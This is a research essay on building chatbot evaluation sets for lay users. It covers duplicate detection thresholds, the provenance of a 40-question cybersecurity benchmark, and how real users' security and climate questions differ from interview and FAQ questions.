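The similarity threshold for treating two questions as duplicates varies between papers. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which describes a test of harmful chatbot behavior built partly from real conversations, sets it at 0.85. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses 0.90 and compares each question together with its correct answer. Including the answer is useful for interview questions such as "What is a VPN?" and "What is a VLAN?", which have much more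 in common than their answers do.

A similarity threshold that works in one study may fail badly in another that uses a different embedding model. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu, 2026) compared two embedding models. Random pairs of questions had an average similarity of about 0 with the first model and between 0.69 and 0.76 with the second, depending on the dataset. A threshold of 0.55, chosen for the first model, treated practically every pair as a match under the second.

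Specialist models also differ in the similarity scores they give. In *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era*, Wang, Prendergast and Lottridge (2025) compared two sets of medical exam questions and got an average similarity of 0.56 from one biomedical model and 0.70 from another. They cite an earlier rule of thumb that treats pairs scoring 0.90 or above as near-duplicates, but warn that such cutoffs may not carry over to other models.

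Setting the threshold with examples from the list itself is safer. The tester labels some pairs of questions as duplicates or not, then picks the threshold that results in the fewest serious mistakes. *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems* (2025) describes a version of this method, in which the researchers chose a threshold of 0.80 because it maximized the F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of merged pairs that really are duplicates, with recall, the share of real duplicates that the program finds.

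F1 gives equal weight to missed duplicates and wrong merges, which a tester may not want. A missed duplicate makes one question count twice, but merging two different questions removes one of them, and later weighting can't restore it. The second mistake is usually worse for a test meant to cover what lay users ask, so a high threshold is safer, with a person checking the pairs just below it. A list of 400 questions has 79,800 possible pairs, too many to read, but a program can sort them by similarity and the tester can read the top few hundred.

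The person judging matches needs a clear rule. Kulkarni and colleagues used a good one when they asked a language model whether a correct and complete answer to the first question would also be a correct and complete answer to the second. At the loose threshold of 0.55, the model classified only 2% to 4% of the matches in two of their datasets as meeting this rule. A pair of questions can meet it in one direction but not the other. A full explanation of how VPNs work may answer "Does a VPN hide my address from websites?", but the answer to that question doesn't explain how VPNs work.

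*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation* uses a much broader definition of a duplicate. Its instructions to the model that writes the questions count two questions as duplicates if they test the same concept, even in different situations. That makes sense for an exam, where a second question on the same concept adds little. It would be a mistake in a test for lay users, because "What is a VPN?" and "Do I need a VPN on hotel wifi?" concern the same concept but call for different answers.

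### Choosing which wording to keep

After the program finds a group of duplicates, the tester must choose which version to show the chatbot. The simplest rule is to keep whichever comes first. *EUDAIMONIA* does this, going through the list in a fixed order and dropping any question too similar to one already accepted.

With this rule, the order of the questions can change how many are kept. Suppose the threshold is 0.85, questions A and B have a similarity of 0.87, B and C also have 0.87, and A and C have 0.80. If the program starts with A, it drops B and keeps C, so two questions remain. If it starts with B, it drops A and C, so only one remains. A fixed order makes the result repeatable, but the tester still has to choose that order. If a polished preparation site comes first, the program keeps that site's wording over similar questions from every other source.

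*A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes another method, SemDeDup, which keeps the version of a question closest to the center of its group. This favors typical wording. If most of the group is textbook phrasing, the method is most likely to remove an unusual version, such as "whats a vpn and do i need it". That may be the version most worth keeping in a test of how well a chatbot answers lay users' questions.

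Duplicates may also have different labels or reference answers. *EUDAIMONIA* combines the labels when the same question appears under several headings, whereas Romaniuk dropped the questions with conflicting scores. Combining works when both labels can be true, but if they contradict each other, someone has to reread the question. Rereading the two conflicting groups out of 947 would have taken a few minutes.

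The questions are worth reading by hand after the automatic steps. In *EUDAIMONIA*, those steps left 368 questions from real conversations, and a manual review removed another 46 because they were not in English or were near-duplicates that the program had missed.

### What happens to frequency

Suppose "What is a VLAN?" appears on five preparation sites and "What should you do if someone takes over your email account?" appears on one. The combined list then contains the VLAN question five times and the email question once. Removing duplicates leaves one copy of each, so they count equally.

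Removing the duplicates discards the 5 to 1 ratio, but this loses no information about lay users, because the ratio measured how many sites published each question. Four of the five sites may have copied the first, and none of them asked the public anything. If the tester keeps all six entries, the score depends mostly on VLANs because website editors copy each other. If the tester removes the repeats, the score depends equally on both questions, as though people asked them equally often, and there is no evidence for that either. In the library example, where half of the visitors' questions were about lost or hacked accounts, both choices would give the email question too little weight.

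Repetition is much more informative when it comes from users. In *Evaluating the retrieval effectiveness of Web search engines*, Lewandowski (2014) wanted a fair sample of searches from a large German web portal. The 16 most popular queries accounted for 3,049,764 searches, as many as the 643,393 least popular queries combined. On average, people typed each of the 16 about 40,000 times as often as each of the rare ones. Removing duplicates and then drawing queries at random would almost certainly have missed all 16. Lewandowski instead sorted the queries by popularity, divided them into ten groups with equal numbers of searches and drew the same number of queries from each group.

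Even with data from real users, the number of times a prompt appears means little until the tester knows who repeated it and why. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found a single prompt template in 81,196 conversations in WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, and removed such templates because they were judged not to represent natural use. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes prompts that recurred month after month on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and suggests that some may be questions people often ask, in which case deleting them would discard evidence of real demand.

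### Keeping a count for each group

When testers remove duplicates, they can keep one version of each question and record how many entries it replaced. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a collection of prompts from computer code, goes further by keeping the repeated prompts and marking them as duplicates. It has 8,169 groups of duplicates, each containing between 2 and 580 prompts.

The note would be 5 for the VLAN question and 1 for the email question. Readers could later use these notes to weight the questions by how widely sites publish them, and those who object to the weighting could check how much it changes the score. Without the notes, they would have to collect the lists again, and the sites may have changed by then.

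People who prepare training data for language models have more experience with duplicates, because the web is full of copied pages. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a collection that keeps one copy of each document and records how many there were. The researchers then used the counts to decide which documents a model should see more than once. The most copied documents were often of poor quality, as were many that appeared only once, so the researchers did not simply favor the highest counts. Interview lists could well show the same pattern, with stale questions among the most copied and odd ones made up by an editor among those that appear only once.

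A single total also doesn't show where the copies came from. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes counting separately how many times a document appeared, on how many websites, and in how many snapshots of the web taken at different times. A tester could do the same for interview questions and save the original wordings too. Five differently worded versions from candidates who interviewed at different companies would be better evidence that employers ask the question than five word-for-word copies, which probably go back to one source.

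Even with a good record of sources, interview questions would be evidence about employers rather than lay users. But the record would at least show which questions came from an interview, which came from an editor, and which have been copied so often that nobody can tell where they started.

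## Forty cybersecurity questions traced to their sources

Patwardhan and colleagues printed all 40 questions from their cybersecurity test and cited their source, so readers can trace the questions. Thirty-three are information questions, such as "What is a Botnet?", and seven are situation questions, which describe a scene and ask what to do or what went wrong. The source is an August 2024 edition of a list on the website of Edureka, a company that sells training courses. Edureka later updated the list as Hiremath's *Top 50 Cyber Security Interview Questions and Answers 2025*.

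Patwardhan and colleagues found the models too inconsistent for companies' important security operations. They made no claim about lay users, but other testers could easily reuse the 40 questions to judge how well a chatbot answers the public. Whether that would work depends on what the questions cover and who first wrote them.

### What the study measured

The study tested seven models, all now well out of date, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. None of its three measures compared a model's answers with a reference answer.

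To measure consistency, a program sent a model the same question several times and compared every pair of answers using Jaccard similarity, cosine similarity and two other similarity scores. Those two also took the order of the characters into account, so they were lower for answers that made the same points in different words. The loosest setting required 70% for Jaccard and cosine similarity and 20% for the other two, and the strictest required 90% and 60%. A question passed if 80% of its pairs of answers were similar enough, and a model passed if 80% of the questions did.

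For self-validation, the program showed a model its own answer and asked whether it was correct, yes or no. For cross-validation, it put the same question to the other models.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. Two older models, Bloom and Meta's OPT, gave the same answer every time, but the other models approved of their answers least. Approval from other models isn't reliable either. One situation question describes a friend's electronic greeting card that can be opened only by clicking on an attachment. OPT replied, "I have to click on the attachment to get the card". Only GPT-4o mini marked this as wrong. Four other models approved it, although each had warned of the danger when answering the same question. This question is one of the closest to ordinary life, and a lay user who followed OPT's answer could have infected their computer.

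Similarity scores also match people's judgments only roughly. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 2,976 people to rate how similar pairs of chatbot answers were in meaning. For a Llama model, the ratings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with four automatic scores when the prompts were questions about a story, but only 0.60 to 0.70 when the prompts were ones that real users had sent to chatbots. The drop was much smaller for a Mistral model, and the cybersecurity study used different similarity scores. Still, the result is a reason to expect automatic consistency scores to be less trustworthy on lay users' messages than on tidy test questions.

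### From fifty questions to forty

An August 2024 copy of the list, NetRiders Academy's *Top 50 Cybersecurity Interview Questions* (2024), has 40 theory questions and ten scenarios. Patwardhan and colleagues used 32 of the theory questions and seven of the scenarios. Their total is 40 rather than 39 because information questions 23 and 25 are both "What is the difference between VPN and VLAN?"

The list contains the VPN and VLAN question only once, so the repeat probably arose when the researchers put their set together. Judging by the order of the questions, someone probably went through the list twice and copied that question both times. The first 23 questions follow the list from item 7 to item 38, with some gaps. The last ten start again from item 1, also in order, and all but the VPN and VLAN question had been missed the first time.

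One repeated question among the 33 can change whether a model passes. A model that is consistent on 26 of the 32 different information questions scores 81% and passes. If the VPN and VLAN question is one of the six it fails, and it fails both copies, it scores 26 out of 33, or 79%, and fails.

Questions 6 and 20, "Explain SSL Encryption" and "Explain SSL and TLS", are near-duplicates. SSL is an old method of encrypting the traffic between a browser and a website, and TLS is its replacement. A full answer to question 20 would also answer question 6, but not the reverse. The overlap came from Edureka, whose original list includes both questions. A search for exact matches would miss it, and the two questions have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.4.

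Six of the eight theory questions that the researchers left out name a type of attack and ask how to prevent it. One of the six is about phishing, which lay users have good reason to ask about. The missing scenarios include a mouse pointer that starts moving and clicking by itself, which could easily happen to someone at home. The paper gives no reason for these omissions, and they may not matter for a study of consistency, but they would make the coverage worse in a test for lay users.

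The list also comes with answers, which a tester might use to grade for accuracy. The answer on VPNs and VLANs is a three-row table, and two of the rows have their descriptions in the wrong columns. For example, grouping workstations into one local network is listed under VPNs, but VLANs do that. The same mistake is in a copy from April 2019, 51Sec's *Top 50 Cybersecurity Interview Questions and Answers* (2019), and was still in Hiremath's list in April 2025. A tester who used these answers to grade the 40 questions could mark a correct answer wrong twice.

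### What the 33 information questions ask for

The table sorts the information questions by the kind of answer they call for, counting the repeated question twice.

| Type | Number | Example | Topics a private person might ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition or explanation | 16 | "What are salted hashes?" | VPNs, firewalls, botnets, cryptography, kinds of hacker |
| Comparison | 7 | "What is the difference between IDS and IPS?" | Symmetric and asymmetric encryption |
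| List | 4 | "What protocols fall under the TCP/IP internet layer?" | Common cyberattacks |
| What to do | 6 | "What steps will you take to secure a server?" | Identity theft, setting up a firewall, resetting a BIOS password, two-factor authentication |

Some questions could go in more than one row. "What are the different layers of the OSI model?" is counted as a list, but a good answer would explain each layer, and moving it would give 17 definitions and three lists. The question on two-factor authentication covers both what it is and how to implement it. Definitions and comparisons make up 23 of the 33 questions (70%), and reclassifying either of these questions would barely change that share.

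The last column covers 11 questions, a third of the total. That count is a judgment, and another reader might get eight or fifteen. A real user did ask a chatbot about covert channels, so it is risky to rule out any textbook question. But someone with no connection to the field is unlikely to ask what port blocking within a LAN is, or how a host-based intrusion detection system differs from a network-based one.

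Even the 11 don't quite fit. "How can identity theft be prevented?" is a sensible question for anyone, but a person whose identity has already been stolen needs to know whom to call first. The second half of the two-factor authentication question is about implementing it "for public websites", which is a job for whoever runs the website. A home user would want to know how to turn it on, or how to log in after losing the phone that receives the codes. The BIOS question is more practical, since the owner of a secondhand laptop might well need to get past the password on the BIOS, the software that starts a computer. The list's answer is to remove a small battery inside the machine, but a useful answer would depend on the laptop's model, which the question doesn't give.

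The 2019 edition had an even more domestic-sounding question, "What is the least that you should have on your home network?" The printed answer is a domain controller (a server that manages the accounts on an office network), a dedicated firewall and a "net-attached toaster". That answer might make a job candidate come across as an enthusiast, but it would be no use to someone setting up a home router.

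### Where the seven situation questions came from

The situation questions look more promising for lay users because they involve greeting cards, bank emails and shared computers. All seven also appear in the *Computer Security Self-Test* (2015), a set of 11 scenarios that the University of California, Santa Cruz, published as part of its security training.

| Question in the study | UCSC scenario | Main changes |
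|---|---|---|
| 1. An e-card from a friend | 3 | No longer sent to a work address; "Justify your answer" added |
| 2. Bills for printing | 7 | Asks what the reader infers; "Justify" added |
| 3. Choosing a password that meets UCSC's rules | 9 | None |
| 4. An email from the bank | 10 | Almost none |
| 5. A campus computer sending spam | 11 | Almost none |
| 6. A Yahoo account used in a computer lab | 5 | The account now belongs to "a friend of mine" |
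| 7. An error in a bank deposit | 6 | Almost none |

The wording is too close for coincidence, but that alone doesn't show who copied whom. The university's self-test is marked as revised in September 2015, and 51Sec's copy of the Edureka list is from April 2019. Edureka probably copied from the university, though it could have published its list some time before 51Sec copied it.

The answers show that the list draws on the university's self-test. They warn readers never to give a password to anyone, even people who "say they work for UCSC, ITS, or other campus organizations". The answer about the mouse that moves by itself tells readers to report it to the university's support center and gives the center's phone number, building and opening hours. Those details would have come from the university, so Hiremath copied the self-test either directly or from someone who had already copied it.

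All ten scenarios in the list come from the self-test. The list leaves out only one of the self-test's scenarios, about a supervisor who asks an employee to log in with her password. It also loses some useful content from the scenario about spam. UCSC gave four other ways a hacker might have got in, and the list kept two. It dropped clicking an unknown link or attachment and downloading an unknown program, both of which a home user can avoid.

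The university wrote for ordinary computer users rather than security professionals. Another presentation in the same series, UCSC's *Introduction to Computer Security* (2015), says that "everyone who uses a computer or mobile device" needs to know how to keep it secure. The main course on UCSC's *Security Awareness Training* page is for faculty, staff and student employees, and the page says good habits can help their families too. The self-test labels the scenarios about printing bills and the Yahoo account "Real-life", so both probably came from incidents on campus.

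The lists are poor evidence that interviewers ask these questions, though some may do so now, perhaps because they found them on a list like Edureka's. Interview Kickstart's *Cyber Security Interview Questions and Answers*, on a site that sells interview coaching, includes five of the university's scenarios among the "most asked" questions of their kind. One of the five is about which password meets UCSC's requirements, and employers in general probably don't often ask candidates about the password rules of one university in California.

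Several websites print the scenarios with their answers, so contamination could partly explain a chatbot's good answer to the bank email question.

The origin of the 32 different theory questions is less clear. Hiremath presents them as common interview questions and says the one about VPNs comes up almost everywhere, but doesn't name any employer or candidate who reported them.

### A quiz for the user

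The situation questions cover problems lay users have, but they are still known-answer questions. The university wrote them to find out whether computer users would behave safely, so the chatbot is asked what it would do in the user's place.

The clearest example is the password question, which gives four passwords and asks which one meets the university's requirements, without saying what they are. A chatbot can guess, because only one option mixes capital letters, small letters, numbers and symbols. A lay user would be more likely to ask why a website keeps rejecting their password.

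The bank question describes an email that reports a problem with the reader's account and provides a link for logging in. UCSC's answer begins with advice to delete the email. A lay user with the same email would probably paste it into the chatbot and ask whether it was real. Sometimes it would be, since banks do send genuine warnings, but every email in the self-test is a threat, so a chatbot that called all of them scams would do well. The most useful part of UCSC's answer is the final advice to contact the sender in a way the reader knows is legitimate. That advice works whether or not the email is genuine, and a grader should look for it.

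The printing scenario is written from the computer staff's point of view. People complain that they were billed for printing they never did, but the bills are correct. The self-test explains that they may have lent a friend their account or forgotten to log out. Someone who received such a bill would tell the chatbot that they were being charged for someone else's printing, without knowing whether the bill was correct. The chatbot would have to ask whether anyone else had used the account and consider a billing error, which the test question rules out.

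In the deposit scenario, one office emails an employee's bank details to another, the second office corrects a mistake, and the employee confirms that everything is fine. The question is "What is wrong here?", and the answer is that ordinary email isn't private enough for bank details. A lay user who didn't know this would have no reason to ask it. But they might ask a chatbot to help write the email, so a better test would be to request a draft that includes an account number and see whether the chatbot mentions the risk.

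## How lay people's questions differ in topic, purpose and wording

No published study seems to directly compare interviewers' questions with lay people's questions about the same field. The indirect evidence comes from a comparison of climate questions, a comparison of organizations' help pages with users' own wording, and several studies of what people ask about security. None of these examined interview questions, so they can show how users' questions differ from those that experts or organizations prepare, but not exactly how they differ from interview questions.

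### Climate questions from a benchmark and from the public

In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) compared ClimaQA, a graduate-level benchmark, with questions people actually asked. A language model wrote ClimaQA's 3,083 questions from textbooks, and experts annotated 540 of them. The real questions were the opening messages of 6,070 chatbot conversations. About half came from members of the French public using ClimateQ&A, a climate chatbot, and the rest came from WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

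The researchers had a language model suggest topics for each text and merge those that meant the same thing, then edited the result into 25 topics. A model also labeled each question with the user's purpose, such as looking up a fact or getting advice, and the form of answer the user probably wanted. A question could have up to three labels of each kind. Three labels had weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, from most to least relevant. The researchers added up the weights to get each source's mix of questions.

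Liu and colleagues compared these mixes using cosine similarity, the same formula that testers use for embeddings. In the library example, the visitors' questions split 50, 30, 20 and 0 across the four types, and the interview list splits 0, 2, 14 and 4. Their similarity is only 0.38. The three collections of chatbot conversations had topic similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 with one another, but the benchmark's mix was very different:

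| | More common in the benchmark | More common among users | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Atmospheric science | Climate policy, energy transition | About 63 percentage points for atmospheric science |
| Purpose | Looking up a fact | General advice, help with writing | About 40 points for looking up a fact |
| Form of answer | A value or name, a brief statement, multiple choice | Paragraphs, lists | Up to 37 points |

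About 60% of the benchmark's questions were meant for looking up a fact, compared with about 20% of users' questions. One benchmark question is about how extra aerosols would change the atmosphere's "radiative balance".

The differences in purpose and form remained when the researchers looked only at questions about atmospheric science, so choosing better topics may not be enough to fix a list of interview questions. A cybersecurity tester could replace every question about office networks with one about online accounts and still have mostly requests for definitions.

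The gap in the form of answers is partly a result of the method. The researchers used each benchmark question's existing format, such as multiple choice, but had a model guess what form of answer users wanted, and few people ask a chatbot for multiple-choice options. The purpose labels are a fairer comparison because a model assigned them to both the benchmark's and users' questions.

Expert authorship doesn't explain the gap in topics. Experts also write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but the reports' mix of topics had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.88 with each collection of users' questions. The panel writes for policymakers and the public, and covers policy and effects on people as well as the physics. Interview questions might likewise be closer to lay users' questions in professions that deal with the public than in those that mostly serve other specialists.

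Liu and colleagues also collected 1,023 questions from four climate communities on Reddit to see whether people ask humans and chatbots about the same things. The topics were largely the same, with a similarity of at least 0.85 between Reddit and the chatbot collections, and people wanted similar forms of answer from both. Their purposes differed more. About 37% of the Reddit questions and 33% of those put to ClimateQ&A asked for reasoning or causes, while users of general chatbots more often wanted help with writing. The researchers kept only Reddit posts phrased as questions, which probably removed some requests for writing help. Even so, the result suggests that forum posts are a reasonable guide to the topics people bring to chatbots, but a poorer guide to the tasks they want done.

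### What people want to know about security

An interviewer would recognize the broad topics of lay users' security questions. Hasegawa, Yamashita and colleagues (2022) studied 445 posts from Yahoo! Chiebukuro, a Japanese question-and-answer site, in *Understanding Non-Experts' Security- and Privacy-Related Questions on a Q&A Site*. The most common theme was cyberattacks, followed by authentication (proving who you are, for example with a password) and security software. The researchers found some of the posts by searching for words such as "security" and "fraud", so they may have missed people who described a problem without using those words.

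Lay people's questions differ in purpose. Thomas and colleagues closely read 250 of the Reddit posts in their collection and recorded the kind of help each person wanted. About 66% wanted to make sense of something, such as whether a job offer was a scam or why an app had stopped syncing. About 40% wanted to know what to do, and 19% wanted reassurance or an outlet for their feelings. In the cybersecurity set that Patwardhan and colleagues used, 70% of the information questions asked for a definition or a comparison.

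Comparisons are especially rare among real users. Kim and colleagues found only four in their sample of 450 security and privacy prompts, with no more than one in any of the nine categories. Comparisons therefore make up at most about 2% of the prompts, however the categories are weighted, compared with 21% of Patwardhan and colleagues' information questions. Interviewers can test two definitions at once by asking "What is the difference between...?", but users seldom have a reason to ask this.

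Many people also want the chatbot to do something. Of the 450 prompts, 62 asked for material such as code, an article or a research idea, and 18 asked for replies to scammers, often to waste their time. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, found a similar range of uses in a much larger set of data. Anthropic had matched over four million prompts to its Claude chatbot with tasks from a US database of occupations. The 100 most common tasks accounted for just over half of all use, and Miller and Tang sorted them into six groups:

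- summarizing
- technical help
- reviewing work
- organizing data
- producing text or other material
- finding information

They identified existing benchmarks that fit real use for only four of the six. Because every prompt in the data is matched with a task from some occupation, the data is a better guide to what people do with chatbots at work than to what they ask about their own lives. But it suggests that a test made up only of questions leaves out much of what people use chatbots for.

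The topics people ask about also change over time. In Thomas and colleagues' data, the share of posts about security tools such as antivirus programs and firewalls fell from 19% in early 2021 to 10% at the end of 2025. The share about scams rose from 24% to 32% in 2024 and then fell to 29%. A list of interview questions that stays much the same for years, as Edureka's did, can't reflect these changes.

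### How organizations and users word the same question

An organization's list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) is supposed to reflect what users ask, but staff usually rewrite the questions. *ORGFAQ* (Lev, Shmueli-Scheuer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who began "Oh no! Ive spilled wine over my favourite rug". A cleaning company's version was "How to remove a wine stain from carpet?" This version leaves out the user's panic and the fact that the stain was on a rug, which might need different treatment from carpet.

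To measure such differences, the researchers collected 1,688 questions about jobs from 170 organizations' FAQ pages and about 134,000 user questions from two Reddit communities on jobs and careers. For each FAQ question, a program found the three closest user questions. Crowd workers then decided whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing. If they didn't, the workers changed the user's question as little as possible until they did. The finished dataset pairs 1,579 FAQ questions with 6,988 user questions.

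| Measure | Organizations' questions | Users' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as formal | 90% | 74% |
| Grammar errors per question | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Average length | 12.0 words | 10.1 words |
| Begins with "should" | Under 2% | 8.1% |

The difference in wording in the last row also reflects a difference in purpose. People who begin a question with "should" usually want advice on a decision, such as whether to apply again after a rejection.

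These figures probably understate the gap. The program selected the user questions closest to the organizations' own, so it left out those unlike anything on an FAQ page, and the crowd workers then made some of the rest more similar still. The short questions also leave little room for background, whereas Thomas and colleagues studied only posts of at least 100 characters, many of which describe what happened and what the person has already tried.

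Lev and colleagues also trained a program to tell organizations' questions from users' questions, and it was right 91.8% of the time. That figure probably overstates the difference in wording, because many of the users' questions came from specialist forums, including ones on statistics and the Ubuntu operating system, and the program could have relied partly on the subject. The users' questions about jobs had the same subjects as the FAQ questions, and the program misclassified 60% of them as organizations' questions.

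Users' wording also varies from one site to another. Questions about home maintenance and repair from Yahoo! Answers averaged 1.70 grammar errors each, while questions about web applications from StackExchange averaged 0.17. A test that only adds spelling mistakes to interview questions would therefore imitate lay users poorly, and its questions would still have the interviewer's purpose.

FAQ questions are closer to what users ask than interview questions are, because organizations write them for the people they serve. But even when they cover the right subject, their wording is tidier than users' own. This is also true of the FAQ pages that supplied many of Prakash and colleagues' 900 security questions.

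### What users include and leave out

Lay users often describe their own circumstances, and these can rule out the standard answer. One person in Thomas and colleagues' collection had changed the password on a hacked gaming account, logged out every device and turned on two-factor authentication, but the hacker could still get in. Recommending a new password and two-factor authentication would repeat what had already failed. The person's computer may have been infected, so a better answer would start with that possibility. Meiklejohn and colleagues allow for this in HelpBench by recording whether each question mentions precautions the user already takes.

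Of the 250 posts that Thomas and colleagues read closely, 57% involved a particular platform or tool. The steps for recovering an Instagram account may be useless on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency trading site. Some posts needed knowledge from outside computing, including financial (15%), relationship (6%) and legal (3%) advice.

Users may give a lot of background and still omit the one fact that matters. Someone whose tablet won't update might mention its age but not that they modified its software.

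Users' messages can also contain mistaken beliefs. HTTPS encrypts the connection to a website but doesn't show that the site's owner is honest. A user quoted by Kim and colleagues wrote that a site had HTTPS, adding "that means is its safe right so nothing to worry about". Another asked about Netflix "banning passwords", when the company had restricted account sharing between households. An interview question about HTTPS tests whether the chatbot can explain encryption, but messages like these also test whether it will correct a user who expects it to agree.

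Ordinary words can be harder to interpret than technical ones. A user who wanted to turn off the "blue tick" on WhatsApp meant the setting for read receipts, which tell a sender that someone has seen a message. But people without professional training can still know technical vocabulary. Some of the Reddit posts discuss in detail how to stay anonymous with Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

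Many people are upset when they write. Thomas and colleagues used a program to label each of the four million posts with one main emotion. It labeled 32% as confused, 22% as annoyed and 16% as afraid, but only 5% as curious. Posts on a public help forum may be more emotional than messages to a chatbot, especially since the researchers excluded people who only wanted to learn about security. Still, a frightened person may find a long answer harder to follow, even if it is entirely correct.

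Lay people often raise more than one problem in the same message. The average Reddit post touched on 1.4 of the nine topics that Thomas and colleagues tracked, such as hacked accounts and scams. Some people asked what was happening, what to do about it and whether they were right to worry. A grader who checks for one correct answer could miss that the chatbot answered only part of the message.

There is less evidence about follow-up questions. Kim and colleagues examined 171 security prompts from 100 chatbot conversations and found that only ten (5.8%) depended on something said earlier, which gives some support for testing with single questions. But a prompt can make sense on its own and still lack a detail the chatbot needs, so the figure doesn't show how often a good answer would begin by asking for more information.

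### One interview question as three lay messages

One of Patwardhan and colleagues' questions asks what two-factor authentication is and how to implement it for public websites. A good interview answer would explain that users prove who they are in two ways, such as with a password and a code from their phone, and then describe how a website could add this to its login page. Lay users might bring a chatbot the same subject in messages like these, which are all invented:

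- "insta keeps telling me to turn on two factor, what even is it and do i need it? i only have one phone"
- "got a new phone and already wiped the old one, now my email wants a code from an app i dont have anymore. my boarding pass is in there and i fly tomorrow"
- "someone from my bank is on the phone, he needs the code they just texted me so he can stop a payment. its fine because i have two factor on right?"

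The Instagram user wants a definition, but one sentence is enough. A good answer then recommends turning the feature on and explains how to save backup codes, because someone with only one phone could be locked out if they lose it.

The traveler already knows what the code is for. The chatbot should suggest looking for a device that is still logged in to the email account, then for saved backup codes, and ask which email service it is so it can explain the recovery process. It should also mention that the airline can probably reissue the boarding pass. Recovering the account may take days, so an accurate answer that covers only the account could still leave the traveler without a boarding pass tomorrow.

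The bank customer first needs to hear "don't read out the code", and then to hang up and call the number on the back of the bank card. Explaining that two-factor authentication can't protect someone who gives the code away is useful only after that. If the customer has already read it out, they should tell the bank immediately.

### Users who do want a definition

The Reddit evidence understates how much lay users' questions resemble interviewers' questions. Thomas and colleagues excluded posts that only asked for educational material, and people can easily look up a definition without posting on a forum. Chatbot conversations include more requests for definitions and educational material. Of the 150 general knowledge prompts in Kim and colleagues' sample, 70 explored a topic as someone might with a search engine.

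When the nine categories are weighted by their size in WildChat, the source of the prompts, the share of requests for general knowledge rises from 33% to about 38%. The share of requests for help in responding to an incident, such as an account ban, falls from 11% to about 5%. These estimates are rough because each category's share is based on only 50 prompts and a prompt could belong to several categories. But they suggest that, at least among WildChat's users, requests for knowledge are much more common than requests for help with an incident.

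People also ask for facts in other fields and on other sites. About 24% of the questions put to ClimateQ&A were meant to look up a fact. *Your Privacy is Your Responsibility* (2025), a study of privacy questions on the question-and-answer site Quora, reports that 88% of those about laws and regulations asked for facts and none asked for guidance. Requests for guidance were common only among questions about how to protect one's privacy, where they made up 47%. Interview questions that ask for facts may therefore represent some kinds of lay question fairly well.

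Some of these users aren't lay people, though. One person on Quora asked how to keep user data private in a "SAAS application" (software that a company provides over the internet) and was probably building one. The climate questions from WildChat included a multiple-choice question about water management and a long exercise on fitting curves to carbon dioxide measurements, both of which look like coursework.

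People do ask chatbots interview questions, but those with professional training are not the lay users being studied. Conversation logs rarely identify the person's occupation. The question "What is a botnet?" could come from a security analyst preparing for an interview or a parent who has just read the word in a letter from their internet provider. The analyst needs an answer that would satisfy an interviewer, while the parent probably needs to know whether a device at home is infected.

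## How a mismatched question set distorts a chatbot's score

A chatbot scores differently on interview questions than on lay users' questions when it answers some types of question better than others, or when it handles the test's wording better than users' own. A short formula separates these two causes.

### Wrong mix and wrong wording

Sort the questions into types, such as definitions and requests for help with an account. For each type *k*, let *q* be its share of the test and *p* its share of users' questions. Let *t* be the proportion of questions of that type that the chatbot answers well in the test's wording, and *u* the proportion it answers well in users' wording. The test score is the sum of *q* times *t* over all types, and the score among users is the sum of *p* times *u*. Adding and subtracting *p* times *t* gives

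$$\sum_k q_k t_k-\sum_k p_k u_k=\sum_k (q_k-p_k)\,t_k+\sum_k p_k\,(t_k-u_k)$$

The first sum on the right is the error from the wrong mix of question types. It is zero if each type makes up the same share of the test as of users' questions, or if the chatbot is equally good at every type. The second sum is the error from the wrong wording, which is zero if the chatbot handles both wordings equally well.

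In the original library example, wording made no difference, so the whole gap between the test score of 95% and the visitors' 55% came from the mix. Suppose instead that the chatbot does worse on some questions when visitors ask them in their own words:

| Type of question | Share of test | Share of visitors' questions | Answered well in test wording | Answered well in visitors' wording | Error from mix (points) | Error from wording (points) |
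|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or hacked account | 0% | 50% | 40% | 30% | −20 | 5 |
| Possible scam | 10% | 30% | 50% | 50% | −10 | 0 |
| What a term means | 70% | 20% | 100% | 75% | 50 | 5 |
| How two technologies differ | 20% | 0% | 100% | – | 20 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 40 | 10 |

The chatbot now answers only 45% of the visitors' questions well, 50 points below its test score. Visitors' wording lowers its score most on definitions, by 25 points, but this adds only 5 points to the total error because definitions are a fifth of their questions.

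A tester who knows how often visitors ask each type of question can weight the test questions to match. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) describes a score weighted this way, which it calls deployment-weighted. The method assumes that the chatbot does equally well on a given type of question in the test and in use. Even if the library's list covered every type, weighting would remove only the error caused by the mix of questions, and the 10 points caused by wording would remain.

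The tester can't work out either error from the test alone. The list has no account questions, so the 40% in the first row is unknown until someone writes a few in textbook style and tries them on the chatbot. "Wording" here covers everything that differs between test questions and users' questions of the same type, including details that users leave out. The formula assumes the tester grades both sets by the same standard. If the tester checks only facts but users also need clear instructions, both scores will be too high.

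### When the mix changes the ranking

Most benchmarks give every question the same weight. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that this treats the questions as a representative sample of what people will ask. They tried other weights on four benchmarks. One method kept a single representative of each group of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Reweighting changed scores by up to 10% and moved models up to five places in a ranking of 14. The weights weren't based on what users ask, so the new rankings aren't more correct than the old ones, but they show how much a ranking can depend on the mix of questions.

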